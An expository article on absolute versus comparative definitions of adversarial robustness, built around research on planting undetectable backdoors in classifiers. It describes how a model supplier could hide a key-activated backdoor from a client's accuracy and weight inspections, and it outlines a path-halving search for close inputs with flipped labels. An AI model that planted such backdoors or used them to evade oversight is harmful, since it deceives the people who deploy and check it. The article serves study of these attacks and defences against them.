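# Absolute and Comparative Definitions of Adversarial Robustness

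## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean to plant them?

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer, or at least the same answer, when somebody makes small deliberate changes to its input. Researchers can define robustness absolutely, by requiring that no attacker can find a harmful change, or comparatively, by requiring that some extra information or access barely helps an attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) faced this choice in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* when they tried to define what a person can learn from seeing someone else's attacks on a model.

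The models in question are classifiers, which take an input and return a label from a fixed set. The input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application. If there are only two labels, such as "refuse" and "approve", we can write them as −1 and 1. A training algorithm builds the classifier from labeled examples.

Classifiers make ordinary mistakes, but small changes to their inputs can also fool them. Two groups of researchers showed this in 2004 for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two other groups independently found an effective way to search for such changes, and one of them, led by Christian Szegedy, produced pairs of images that look identical to a person but get different labels from a neural network. The US standards agency NIST (2025), whose catalogue of attacks recounts this history, still lists mitigation as an open challenge,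 and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

An adversarial example is an input x′ that lies within a distance γ of another input x and makes the model give a different or a wrong answer. The distance γ, called the perturbation radius, is the largest change that counts as small. For inputs made of bits, the distance might be the number of bits that differ.

### Different or wrong?

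The "or" in that definition obscures a disagreement. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term, complained that the field had no standard definition of it. He wanted to judge the model's answer against "some absolute standard of correct behavior" and no longer required the change to be small.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the competing definitions by what they compare with h(x′), the model's label for x′. The prediction-change definition uses h(x), the model's label for x, so the pair counts if h(x′) ≠ h(x), whatever the truth is. The error definition uses c(x′), the true label of x′, so x′ counts only if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

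Suppose the correct rule for a small loan is to approve anyone who earns at least 30,000 a year, and let γ be 200. A model that follows this rule refuses an applicant on 29,950 and approves one on 30,050. The two incomes are within γ of each other but get different labels, so the pair counts on the prediction-change reading. It does not count on the error reading, because the model has made no mistake. A worse model, which approves only applicants who earn at least 31,000, refuses applicants on 30,400 and 30,500. Both refusals are errors, but the prediction does not change between them.

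Diochnos and colleagues identify two assumptions under which the readings agree: the model labels the original input correctly, and the correct label does not change within the radius. Both are reasonable for photographs, where a human viewer decides the correct label and cannot see the perturbation. Some definitions include the first assumption. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), for example, counts a perturbed input as adversarial only if the model labelled the original correctly. The loan rule violates the second assumption at its threshold, as does any rule with a sharp cut-off.

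The readings can give very different values for the same model. Diochnos and colleagues showed this for a very simple family of rules, which answer yes only if every bit on a certain list is 1. They drew inputs uniformly at random and measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker has to flip. Changing the prediction takes, on average, about half as many flips as there are bits on the model's list. Causing an error takes, on average, at most one more flip than the length of the shorter list, the model's or the true one (provided the two rules differ at all). Suppose the model has 100 bits on its list but the truth depends on only two. Changing its prediction takes about 50 flips, so by that measure it looks very robust. Causing an error takes at most three on average, because setting the two bits that matter to 1 makes the right answer yes, while the model's answer is almost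 certainly still no.

The error reading is closer to what a bank would care about, but it requires knowing the true label of the perturbed input x′, which usually nobody has labelled. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) cites this difficulty and instead compares the model's prediction with the true label of the original input x. This third option works as long as the true label does not change between x and x′. The prediction-change reading needs no labels, so anyone who can run the model can check it. According to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Szegedy's group and much of the later literature use this reading. Goldwasser and colleagues also use it in their formal definitions, although they mention in their overview that a flipped label amounts to an adversarial example if the model was right on the original input.

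### A bank, a supplier and a key

Two cryptographers, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, wrote the 2022 paper with two postdoctoral researchers, Michael Kim and Or Zamir. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, they started by asking whether a backdoor could ever be completely undetectable. Other researchers had been hiding backdoors in models for some years, mostly by trial and error, and a backdoor would stay hidden until another group found a way to detect it. The four wanted definitions and proofs, and presented theirs at that year's Foundations of Computer Science conference.

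The paper's running example is a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications that it held back. This test catches a bad model, but not a good model with a hidden mechanism that only very unusual inputs trigger, because a random sample of applications will almost never contain such an input. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each customer which few digits of the application to change, perhaps the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves it.

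Goldwasser and colleagues model the scheme as a pair of algorithms.

- **Backdoor** is a training algorithm. It draws labelled examples from the data, as an honest one would, and returns a classifier h̃ along with a secret key bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ at distance at most γ from x such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The flip has to work for every x in a designated "backdoor set", and the paper's main constructions aim to make it work for all inputs. The definition doesn't depend on whether the original label was correct, so Activate could just as easily turn an approval into a refusal, though Snoogle's customers would have no reason to pay for that.

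A planted example is an input that Activate produces, and the key holder is whoever has bk. Like classifiers generally, the model may well also have natural adversarial examples, which nobody planted.

"Backdoor" often has a narrower meaning in the security literature. In the attacks that NIST classifies as backdoor poisoning, the attacker puts a fixed pattern into some of the training data and later shows the model the same pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues do not require the attacker to alter the training data, and the change that Activate makes can differ for every input.

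### What an attacker can afford

When cryptographers say that nobody without the key can do something, they mean that an efficient attacker without the key has at most a negligible chance of doing it. They limit the claim to efficient attackers because a person with unlimited time could try every possible key. The meanings of "efficient" and "negligible" both depend on a number n, called the security parameter.

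The security parameter, n, is a setting the designer chooses, often the length of a secret key in bits. At n = 128, there are 2^128 possible keys. Rosulek estimates in *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* that even 2^128 elementary computer steps would take the effort of a billion human civilisations.

An attacker is efficient if the attack's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Boneh and Shoup's *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (2017) suggests 10,000 computers running for ten years as a practical limit for a determined and wealthy adversary.

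A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below one over every polynomial in n. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n⁵ is not. Boneh and Shoup regard a probability of 2^−100, about one in 10^30, as zero for all practical purposes. The definition uses polynomials because attackers can retry. An efficient attacker has time for only polynomially many attempts, and a negligible chance multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

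These definitions describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they don't determine whether a particular attack on a particular model is practical. An algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as efficient, although nobody could ever run it. Boneh and Shoup warn that the formal terms capture the intuition only very crudely. For the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues also have to assume that the inputs are longer than n bits, so a form with two or three short fields would be too short.

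### When nobody can tell

With these terms one can say what it means to hide a backdoor. The comparison is with an honest training algorithm, Train, which the supplier was supposed to use. Imagine an efficient test A that examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every such test,

|Pr[A outputs 1 on a model from Train] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a model from Backdoor]|

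is negligible. A test may raise the alarm often or seldom, but it must do so almost equally often for both kinds of model, and then its alarm carries no information. The definition has two main forms, which differ in what the test gets to see.

In the black-box form, A can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels. Quanta Magazine connects this with a company that has no machine-learning staff, hands over its data without specifying a method, and tries out the model it gets back. In the white-box form, A receives the model's full description, including every weight (the numbers set during training). This fits a company that knows exactly which model it wants, lacks the computing power to train it, and inspects the result closely. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee for a supplier hiding something in the model, since a test that can read the weights can also run the model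 on any input.

Under either form of undetectability, a backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would expose the backdoor. So a supplier who wants to stay hidden has to deliver a model that works well, and the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare among real applications. The bank's check on its held-back data is therefore bound to pass.

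### What the customers know

The discussion so far concerns the bank, which sees the model and perhaps its weights. Snoogle's customers see their applications before and after cleaning. A customer who bought the service many times, choosing the applications carefully, could collect many such pairs and perhaps work out the trick from them. Customers could then clean their friends' applications for free, and the bank would be exposed to anyone who had ever bought from Snoogle, as well as to Snoogle itself. Undetectability does not exclude this. Goldwasser and colleagues treat the protection of the trick as a separate property, and call a backdoor that has it non-replicable.

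Customers who can buy planted examples should not be able to make their own, and this requirement can be defined in two ways. Under the absolute definition, a customer without the key cannot produce any new adversarial example. Under the comparative definition, having planted examples raises a customer's chance of producing a new one by at most a negligible amount over the chance of someone who has only the model. Goldwasser and colleagues use the comparative definition and explain why in Remark 4.8, which follows the formal definition.

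The absolute wording is more natural, and it is still used. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes of a lecture Vaikuntanathan gave at MIT in April 2026, describes non-replicability as the property that, given only the backdoored model, it is computationally hard to find a nearby input with a flipped label. That version makes no comparison and leaves out the customers' purchases.

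## Why might a ban on every new adversarial example be impossible to satisfy?

Remark 4.8 starts from the formal definition, under which an attacker wins by producing two inputs within γ of each other that the backdoored model h̃ labels differently. The altered input must not be one that Activate returned to this attacker, because otherwise a customer could win by submitting an altered input they had bought. The definition does not mention the key or otherwise restrict how the attacker finds the pair.

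The other premise concerns the model h̃, which, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, may have adversarial examples besides the planted ones. Snoogle's loan classifier might have been fragile before anyone tampered with it. Somebody who has never heard of Snoogle might then find two nearly identical applications with different outcomes. Under the rule that person wins, so the absolute requirement fails however well Snoogle guards its key.

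Snoogle could not avoid this problem by repairing the model. Suppose an attacker can find close pairs in honestly trained models just by submitting inputs and reading the labels. If the same attack usually failed on Snoogle's model, the bank could run it as a test and become suspicious when it found nothing. So a backdoor that is undetectable, even if only in the black-box sense, has to leave this weakness in place. The main theorem about non-replicable backdoors states that one exists for every training procedure and is also black-box undetectable, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Under the absolute requirement, the theorem would be false for any training procedure whose models are easy to attack in this way.

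Goldwasser and colleagues conclude only that an absolute definition "may not be satisfiable at all". They don't prove that it is impossible to satisfy, or present a model that fails the requirement. Their remark also leaves a small gap, because they say only that natural adversarial examples may exist, while the requirement is that an attacker cannot produce one. They fill this gap in their overview, where they say that such examples may be easy to find even without planted ones to look at.

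### Three strengths of the ban

The strongest possible ban requires that no two close inputs anywhere have different labels. Any backdoored model violates it, because x and Activate(x) are such a pair, so the ban would need an exception for planted examples. Even so, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, describe research on provable robustness up to then as trying to rule out even the existence of adversarial examples.

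One can weaken the ban by allowing close pairs to exist as long as no efficient attacker can find one. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) argues for this on the grounds that an adversarial example does no damage if it is too hard to find. Cryptographers limit their claims about secret keys in the same way. Under the weaker ban, the attacker may still search the whole input space and choose both members of the pair. Goldwasser and colleagues give their attacker the same freedom, so an absolute version of their definition would be as strong as this weaker ban.

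A weaker ban doesn't let the attacker choose the starting point. Garg and colleagues define it through a game. A challenger trains a classifier h, draws a fresh example x from the data, and gives the attacker x and its correct label. The attacker may query h and draw more data before submitting an altered input x′. The attack succeeds if x′ differs from x in at most a fixed number of bits and h gives x′ a label other than the correct label of x. Some of their classifiers can also reject an input as suspicious, and a rejected input doesn't count as a success. Because an ordinary classifier makes mistakes on unaltered inputs too, Garg and colleagues allow a base rate of success and require that no efficient attacker does more than negligibly better.

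Being able to choose the starting point gives an attacker a large advantage. Take the correct loan rule from before, with its threshold of 30,000 and γ = 200, and suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly between 10,000 and 110,000. An attacker who can choose both inputs can pick 29,950 and 30,050 and win every time on the prediction-change reading. An attacker who has to start from a random applicant can change the answer only if that applicant's income is within 200 of the threshold, which is true of about 0.4% of applicants.

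### Halving the path

The following short derivation, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not give, shows that on the prediction-change reading their "may" is too cautious for almost any model that anyone would want to use.

Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, the distance is the number of bits that differ, and the attacker knows two inputs a and b with different labels. Changing a into b one bit at a time gives a path of inputs, and somewhere along it two consecutive inputs must have different labels. These two inputs differ in a single bit, so they are a close pair for any γ of at least 1, and the strongest ban cannot be satisfied.

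Finding the pair takes hardly any work:

1. Ask the model for the label of the input halfway along the path.
2. That label cannot equal both the label of a and the label of b, so it differs from at least one of them. Keep the half of the path between the midpoint and an end whose label differs from it.
3. Repeat until the two ends are within γ of each other.

Say the inputs have 3,072 binary coordinates, the number of values in a 32 by 32 colour image, with each value reduced to a single bit. At worst, a and b differ in all of them. Each query to the model roughly halves the distance between the ends, so the attacker needs at most 12 queries to reduce it to 1. With γ = 50 the attacker could stop after six, when the distance is at most 48. Doubling the number of coordinates adds only one query, so the attack is efficient, and a ban on finding close pairs is as impossible to satisfy as a ban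 on their existence.

If the inputs are real numbers, the attacker can instead repeatedly halve the straight line between two inputs that get different answers. With the loan rule, the attacker could start from a refusal at 20,000 and an approval at 60,000. The midpoint, 40,000, is approved, so the search continues between 20,000 and 40,000. After eight halvings, the attacker has a refusal at about 29,844 and an approval at 30,000, which are less than 200 apart.

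The search is an old, standard tool in property testing, where researchers ask how few values of an unknown function one has to look up to tell whether it has some property. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, use it to find which coordinates a function depends on, since a one-bit change that alters the output shows that the function depends on that bit. Chen and Waingarten (2019), in *Testing Unateness Nearly Optimally*, give the number of lookups in general form, as the logarithm of the path's length, and note that using binary search in this area is not new.

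This requires knowing two inputs with different labels, which is rarely difficult. A bank's customers usually know of an approved application and a refused one. Otherwise, an attacker can try random applications. If the model approves one in a hundred, it takes about 100 tries on average to get an approval.

The search fails if the model gives every input the same label, or if it hides its second label so well that no efficient attacker can find an input that receives it. For example, a model could refuse every application that lacks a certain 128-bit password, provided that nobody can read the password off the model's description. Neither model would be very useful to a bank. The search path must also stay within the model's valid inputs, but this is no restriction for Goldwasser and colleagues, who work with all strings of bits or all lists of real numbers. The search needs no planted examples,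 so an attacker in the ideal game can run it too, which also affects the comparative definition.

Path-halving is much less of a threat when the attacker must start from a given real input. The inputs halfway between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are mixtures that no camera would produce, and the close pair it finds may lie more than a thousand bits from either photograph. The search therefore shows that the model's answer changes abruptly somewhere, but not that it does so near anything a user would submit. Theorems about high-dimensional space show that attackers can still succeed for some distributions. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that when the coordinates are independent and the classifier has a constant error rate, an efficient attack needs to change only on the order of √n of n coordinates. But Garg and colleagues constructed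 an artificial learning problem and a two-label classifier that efficient attackers almost never fool from a random starting point, although attackers with unlimited time succeed about half the time. This weakest ban can therefore be satisfied in at least some cases.

### If only mistakes count

The pair the search found at the loan threshold harms nobody, since both labels are correct. It doesn't count as an adversarial example on the error reading, and a classifier that is right everywhere has none at any radius. Diochnos and colleagues point out that such a classifier's risk under attack can still be large on the prediction-change reading, or if one compares the model's label for the altered input with the true label of the original. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) adopts the error reading because even a perfect classifier can have positive risk on the original-label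 comparison.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) observes that the difference is greatest when the radius covers the whole input space. The classifier with the least risk is then a constant function if predictions are compared with the original input's true label, but the true rule under the error reading. Path-halving also leads to constant models, but at a radius of only one bit, because the ban applies to every input while the risk is an average over inputs.

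On the error reading, the argument of Remark 4.8 also needs the premise that the honest model makes mistakes that an attacker can find. This is an empirical claim, though a safe one for most models. If a loan classifier is wrong about one application in a hundred, somebody with a file of past applications and their correct outcomes will find a mistake after checking about 100 of them. Many definitions also require a nearby original that the model gets right. Path-halving can supply one if the attacker starts from one input the model gets right and one it gets wrong, and instead checks at each midpoint whether the model is right. Twelve halvings again lead to two inputs that differ in one bit, and this time the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

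The weak point of this version is again that it needs correct labels. Someone has to label every midpoint, and a mixture of a cat and a dog may have no correct label. Garg and colleagues note that when adversarial examples are defined as errors, it makes sense to give the attacker access to the true labelling function. Without that access, an attacker may find an error and be unable to recognise it.

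### What the 2026 lecture notes assume

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues nevertheless use the absolute wording in their MIT lecture notes. They require that, without the key, it be hard to find an x′ within the permitted distance β of x that gets a different label. They do not say who chooses x. If the attacker does, path-halving defeats the requirement for every model with two known labels. A smaller β doesn't help, because the attacker can keep halving the path until the two inputs differ in one bit.

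The wording is easier to defend if x comes from real data, but it then depends on the assumption that, for a typical input to the honest model, no efficient attacker can find a change of size β that flips the label. The notes do not state this assumption. They attribute the hardness to the backdoored inputs being "cryptographically sparse", meaning that an outsider has practically no chance of finding one by chance. This explains why planted examples are hard to find, but not why natural ones would be.

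An earlier part of the same lecture makes this assumption harder to take for granted. It argues that if a classifier is wrong on even 1% of uniformly random n-bit inputs, almost every input lies within about √n bit flips of an error. This doesn't contradict the later wording, because the planted changes can be much smaller than √n. The notes allow β to be n^ε for any ε above zero. With a million bits and ε = 1/4, the key holder would change about 32 bits, while √n is 1,000. The absolute wording assumes that the honest model is still safe from outsiders at 32 flips. The 1,000-flip bound doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to believe it.

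Remark 4.8 describes a case in which the assumption holds by stipulation. Goldwasser and colleagues write that if the honest training algorithm produces models that are robust to adversarial examples, then a non-replicable backdoor also has the absolute property, meaning that nobody without the key can find a new adversarial example, even after asking for planted ones. The lecture's wording is a fair shorthand for that case. As a general definition, it would disqualify a backdoor because of adversarial examples that the model had before the backdoor was planted.

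Other papers that build on the 2022 work, including *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), have kept the comparison. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses an absolute requirement, but it concerns collisions, which are different inputs to which the model gives nearly the same output. It must be hard for outsiders to produce even one collision, and the paper explicitly motivates this requirement with an honest model in which collisions are already hard to find.

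## Do high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Several theorems from 2018 seem to show that when inputs have many coordinates, almost every input has an adversarial example nearby. Path-halving does not show this for a typical input, such as the next loan application. The theorems rest on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure.

### How far away is the nearest mistake?

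Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and a model mislabels 1% of them. (From here on, n is the number of coordinates, not the security parameter.) Let f(x) be the smallest number of bits an attacker must flip to turn x into an input that the model mislabels. Flipping one bit of x changes f(x) by at most 1. For example, if x is 40 flips from the nearest error, any string that differs from x in one bit is at most 41 flips from that error.

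McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality, which *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* also uses, applies to any function f of n independent coordinates that changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes. If a is the average of f, the chance that f is b or more below a is at most exp(−2b²/n). Applying the inequality to −f gives the same bound for values b or more above a.

1. The distance f(x) is zero exactly when x is itself an error, which happens with probability ε, here 0.01. Zero lies a below the average, so ε ≤ exp(−2a²/n). Rearranging gives a ≤ √(n ln(1/ε)/2). With n = 10,000, the average distance to an error is at most 151.7 flips.
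2. The chance that f(x) exceeds its average by b or more is at most exp(−2b²/n), which is 1% when b = 151.7.

Adding the two numbers shows that at least 99% of all inputs lie within about 304 bit flips of an error. That is 3% of the bits, while two random strings differ in about half of them. With a million bits, the distance is about 3,035 flips, or 0.3% of the bits.

Making the model more accurate helps very little, because the bound on the distance to an error depends on the error rate only through its logarithm. Even if the model mislabels one input in a million instead of one in a hundred, 99% of the 10,000-bit inputs are still within 415 bit flips of an error.

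The reason is easier to see for a particular set of errors. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the model is wrong on every string with at most 4,884 ones, which is about 1% of all strings. About 99% of strings have at most 5,116 ones, so changing at most 232 ones to zeros turns any of them into an error. The number of ones in a random string of n bits varies by only about √n, so nearly all strings are within a few times √n changes of an error. Harper proved that no other set of the same size is harder to reach, so the bound of 304 is somewhat loose and the exact figure is about 232.

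The same argument applies to the prediction-change reading, even if the model makes no mistakes, when the set of errors is replaced by the set of inputs that receive a certain label. For example, if the model refuses at least half of all strings, 99% of strings lie within 211 flips of one it refuses.

### A limit on the attacker's effort

An attacker might need as many as 304 flips, but errors can be closer than that. If the errors are scattered at random over 1% of the strings instead of grouped at one end, then about 100 of the 10,000 neighbours that differ from a string in one bit are errors. Practically every input is then one flip from an error, although the error rate is unchanged.

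So a bank that knows its model's error rate cannot treat 304 flips, or any smaller number, as a safe distance, and an attacker limited to 20 flips cannot conclude that an adversarial example is within reach. For a radius well below √n, concentration of measure does not determine whether an adversarial example exists within that radius. That depends on how the model's mistakes are arranged among the possible inputs.

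### What did the 2018 theorems prove?

*The Curse of Concentration* uses the error reading and applies whenever the input distribution is concentrated under the chosen distance, meaning that nearly all inputs lie close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from such a set. The paper proves that if the model's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

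The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. By concentration, all but a share α(b) of all inputs would then lie within b of this set. Errors make up more than α(b) of the inputs, so at least one error would be within b of the set, which contradicts how the set was chosen. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error, and applying concentration again to these inputs shows that almost all inputs are near an error.

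Many textbook distributions are concentrated in this sense. For Euclidean distance, the paper lists Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. It also lists random permutations and strings with independent coordinates, whatever each coordinate's distribution. The theorem does not apply to a model that makes no mistakes.

The other main theorem closes this gap. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the original-label comparison, so their theorem covers even perfect classifiers. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each of its n coordinates between 0 and 1, and assume that the images of a class have a bounded probability density. Let U be the highest value of that density, so that U = 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. If the model assigns the class at most half of the cube, then with probability at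 least

1 − U · exp(−πγ²)/(2πγ)

a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance γ. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from the proof.)

For a 32 by 32 colour image, n is 3,072, and two random points of the cube are about 22.6 apart. If a class is spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and the formula with γ = 1 gives at least 98.6%. A distance of 1 is equivalent to shifting every coordinate by less than 5 of its 255 brightness steps, which a viewer would hardly notice. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for attackers who may change only a limited number of coordinates. For the same class, changing 136 of the 3,072 coordinates would be enough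 in 99% of cases.

The measure of distance matters a great deal here. Studies of image classifiers commonly limit the largest change to any single coordinate, often to 8 of the 255 steps. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues obtain the same formula with this distance as with the Euclidean one. At γ = 8/255, the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative, even for a perfectly even class. They add that a better proof could not improve the formula much, because it is nearly exact for some sets.

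These two papers are a main source of the claim that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable, but Shafahi and colleagues do not quite endorse it. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit on robustness depends on the data, how distance is measured and the strength of the attacker. They also list ways to avoid the limits in their theorems, such as letting the model answer "don't know" on most of the cube.

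### Real images are not spread out

The most important of these escapes is a very high U. Suppose a class of images uses only the darker half of the brightness range in every coordinate. This seemingly mild restriction confines the class to 2^−3072 of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2^3072. The formula then guarantees nothing until γ reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points of the cube. Real classes of images are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

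In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how concentrated some standard image collections are. They searched for a set of possible errors that contains at least a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within the permitted distance. If few other images are that close to the set, a model could in principle make exactly those errors and be robust nearly everywhere else.

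When the limit was on the change to each coordinate, they covered the densest groups of training images with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then counted how many unseen test images lay in or near this set. For Euclidean distance, they built the error set from balls instead. They also proved that the result from the best sets of these kinds converges to the true answer as the number of boxes or balls and the number of images grow together.

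The results below are for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column gives published figures for models that other researchers trained to resist attacks.

| Images and permitted change | Share of images in the error set, then in or near it | Trained model's error rate, then its error rate under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 per coordinate | 1.35%, then 8.28% | 1.20%, then 10.70% |
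| MNIST, Euclidean distance 1.5 | 1.08%, then 2.12% | 1.00%, then 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per coordinate | 14.22%, then 29.21% | 12.70%, then 52.96% |

If these images were as concentrated as random bits, nearly all of them would be close to a set containing 1% of them. The sets that Mahloujifar and colleagues found had far fewer images nearby. In the first row, the trained model is close to the estimated limit, so concentration could account for most of its weakness. In the other two rows, the model is much less robust than the estimated limit would allow. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

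The method may understate the gap between the error sets and the trained models, because a better search could only find error sets with fewer images nearby, and a better attack could only raise the trained models' figures. The trained models date from 2018 and 2019, so the gap may have changed since, but the estimates for the error sets do not depend on which models have been trained. Those estimates leave open whether a learning algorithm could ever find a model that makes exactly those errors.

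### Must a robust class occupy a tiny volume?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. Suppose a classifier fails with probability at most δ, counting both ordinary mistakes and successful attacks within Euclidean distance γ. They prove that at least one class then has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nγ), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

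Pal and colleagues call such a class concentrated, meaning that its data are packed into a small part of the space. This is confusing because the word means almost the opposite in the 2018 theorems, where nearly everything is close to any large set. The rest of this section follows Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who call tightly packed data "localized" instead.

The proof relies on the fact that a robustly classified input must lie deeper than γ inside the region with its label, while in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about one part in 25 trillion of its volume. If the classifier is robust for most of a class, most of that class must lie in the tiny part of the region deeper than γ.

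The bound is weak when C is large, as it is for a classifier that gives every input the same label. If 95% of the inputs are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is robust on 95% of them, and the theorem then requires little localization.

Localization is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but it is not sufficient, because two classes could be packed into the same small set, and then no classifier could be accurate. Pal and colleagues add the condition that the classes lie far enough apart, and prove that a robust classifier then exists. In one of their examples, a class lies on a sphere and its density rises without limit towards a single point. U is then infinite, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous, and cutting the sphere with a plane gives a robust classifier. The 2018 theorems remain true, but they are informative only for classes whose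 probability is spread out.

### What happens at higher resolution?

If adversarial examples arise because the data are spread out, adding pixels need not make classifiers more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by enlarging the MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the Euclidean distance at which every classifier becomes vulnerable. The image's Euclidean norm also doubles, so the ratio of the two stays the same even though the image has four times as many coordinates.

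Shafahi and colleagues also compared the enlarged digits, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Models for the photographs were much easier to fool, even after training to resist attacks. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the photographs' greater variety, which gives their classes a lower U.

Unlike an image enlarged by copying pixels, a real photograph at a higher resolution contains more detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large images and shrank them to several sizes. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and computer-generated pictures that the model had to sort by the program that made them.

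They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. For an average class of seeds, the box's volume was about exp(−0.80n) at 32 by 32 pixels and exp(−2.91n) at 96 by 96. Since n also grows ninefold, the classes become far more localized as the resolution rises.

These exponents are rough estimates. Images at the larger size have 27,648 coordinates, and the researchers reached their minimum of 30,000 images per class only by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a much smaller number of originals. A box fitted to so few independent images will tend to be too small. But the conclusion does not depend on precise exponents. At the distortions that fool real models, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing unless the exponent is below about 0.0003, and the smallest that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report for any class is 0.66.

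The theorems therefore give no prediction for these images, but the models still became easier to fool at higher resolutions. The researchers trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and three image collections. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per coordinate needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the generated ones.

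Whether the attacker's job becomes easier depends on how distance is measured. The larger images have 39 times as many coordinates, so the total Euclidean length of the change still grows, by a factor of about 2.6 for the food images and 1.3 for the generated ones. The larger images would be safer by this measure for a fixed Euclidean radius γ, but they are more exposed for a fixed change per pixel, which is closer to what a viewer notices.

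The experiment also tests trained networks, whereas the theorems cover every possible classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from how neural networks are built. Since their measurements rule out the existing geometric explanation, the networks are at least as plausible a cause.

### Can an efficient attacker find the mistake?

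Even where the 2018 theorems apply, they prove only that an adversarial example exists. Its existence violates the strongest version of the ban, but not the two versions that concern efficient attackers.

An attacker who flips bits at random will almost never succeed. For the model that is wrong on every string with at most 4,884 ones, an attacker starting from a typical string with 5,000 ones must reduce the number of ones by 116. Flipping 304 bits at random turns about as many ones into zeros as zeros into ones, so the total typically changes by only about 17.

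Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, proved that a cleverer search succeeds whenever the coordinates are independent. The attacker must be able to sample inputs and test whether an input belongs to the target set, such as the set of errors. If this set contains a share ε of the inputs, their algorithm starts from a random input and reaches the set with probability at least 1 − δ. It changes at most on the order of √(n ln(1/εδ)) coordinates, which matches the existence theorem up to a constant factor. It runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The efficient attack in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* achieved distances of order √n only for larger sets, whose share shrinks very slowly, if at all, as n grows.

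The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it evaluates the probability that the string will end up in the target set if all later coordinates are random, and it changes the current value if another would raise that probability by a large enough factor. An attacker can estimate the probability by completing the string at random many times and running the test on each completion.

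Most of these completions are far from the original input. Etesami and colleagues prove that a search needs exponentially many tests if it tests only inputs within the permitted distance, or if it fixes all its test inputs in advance. An attacker who can test inputs only by submitting them to a bank would therefore have to send many applications that are very different from the original.

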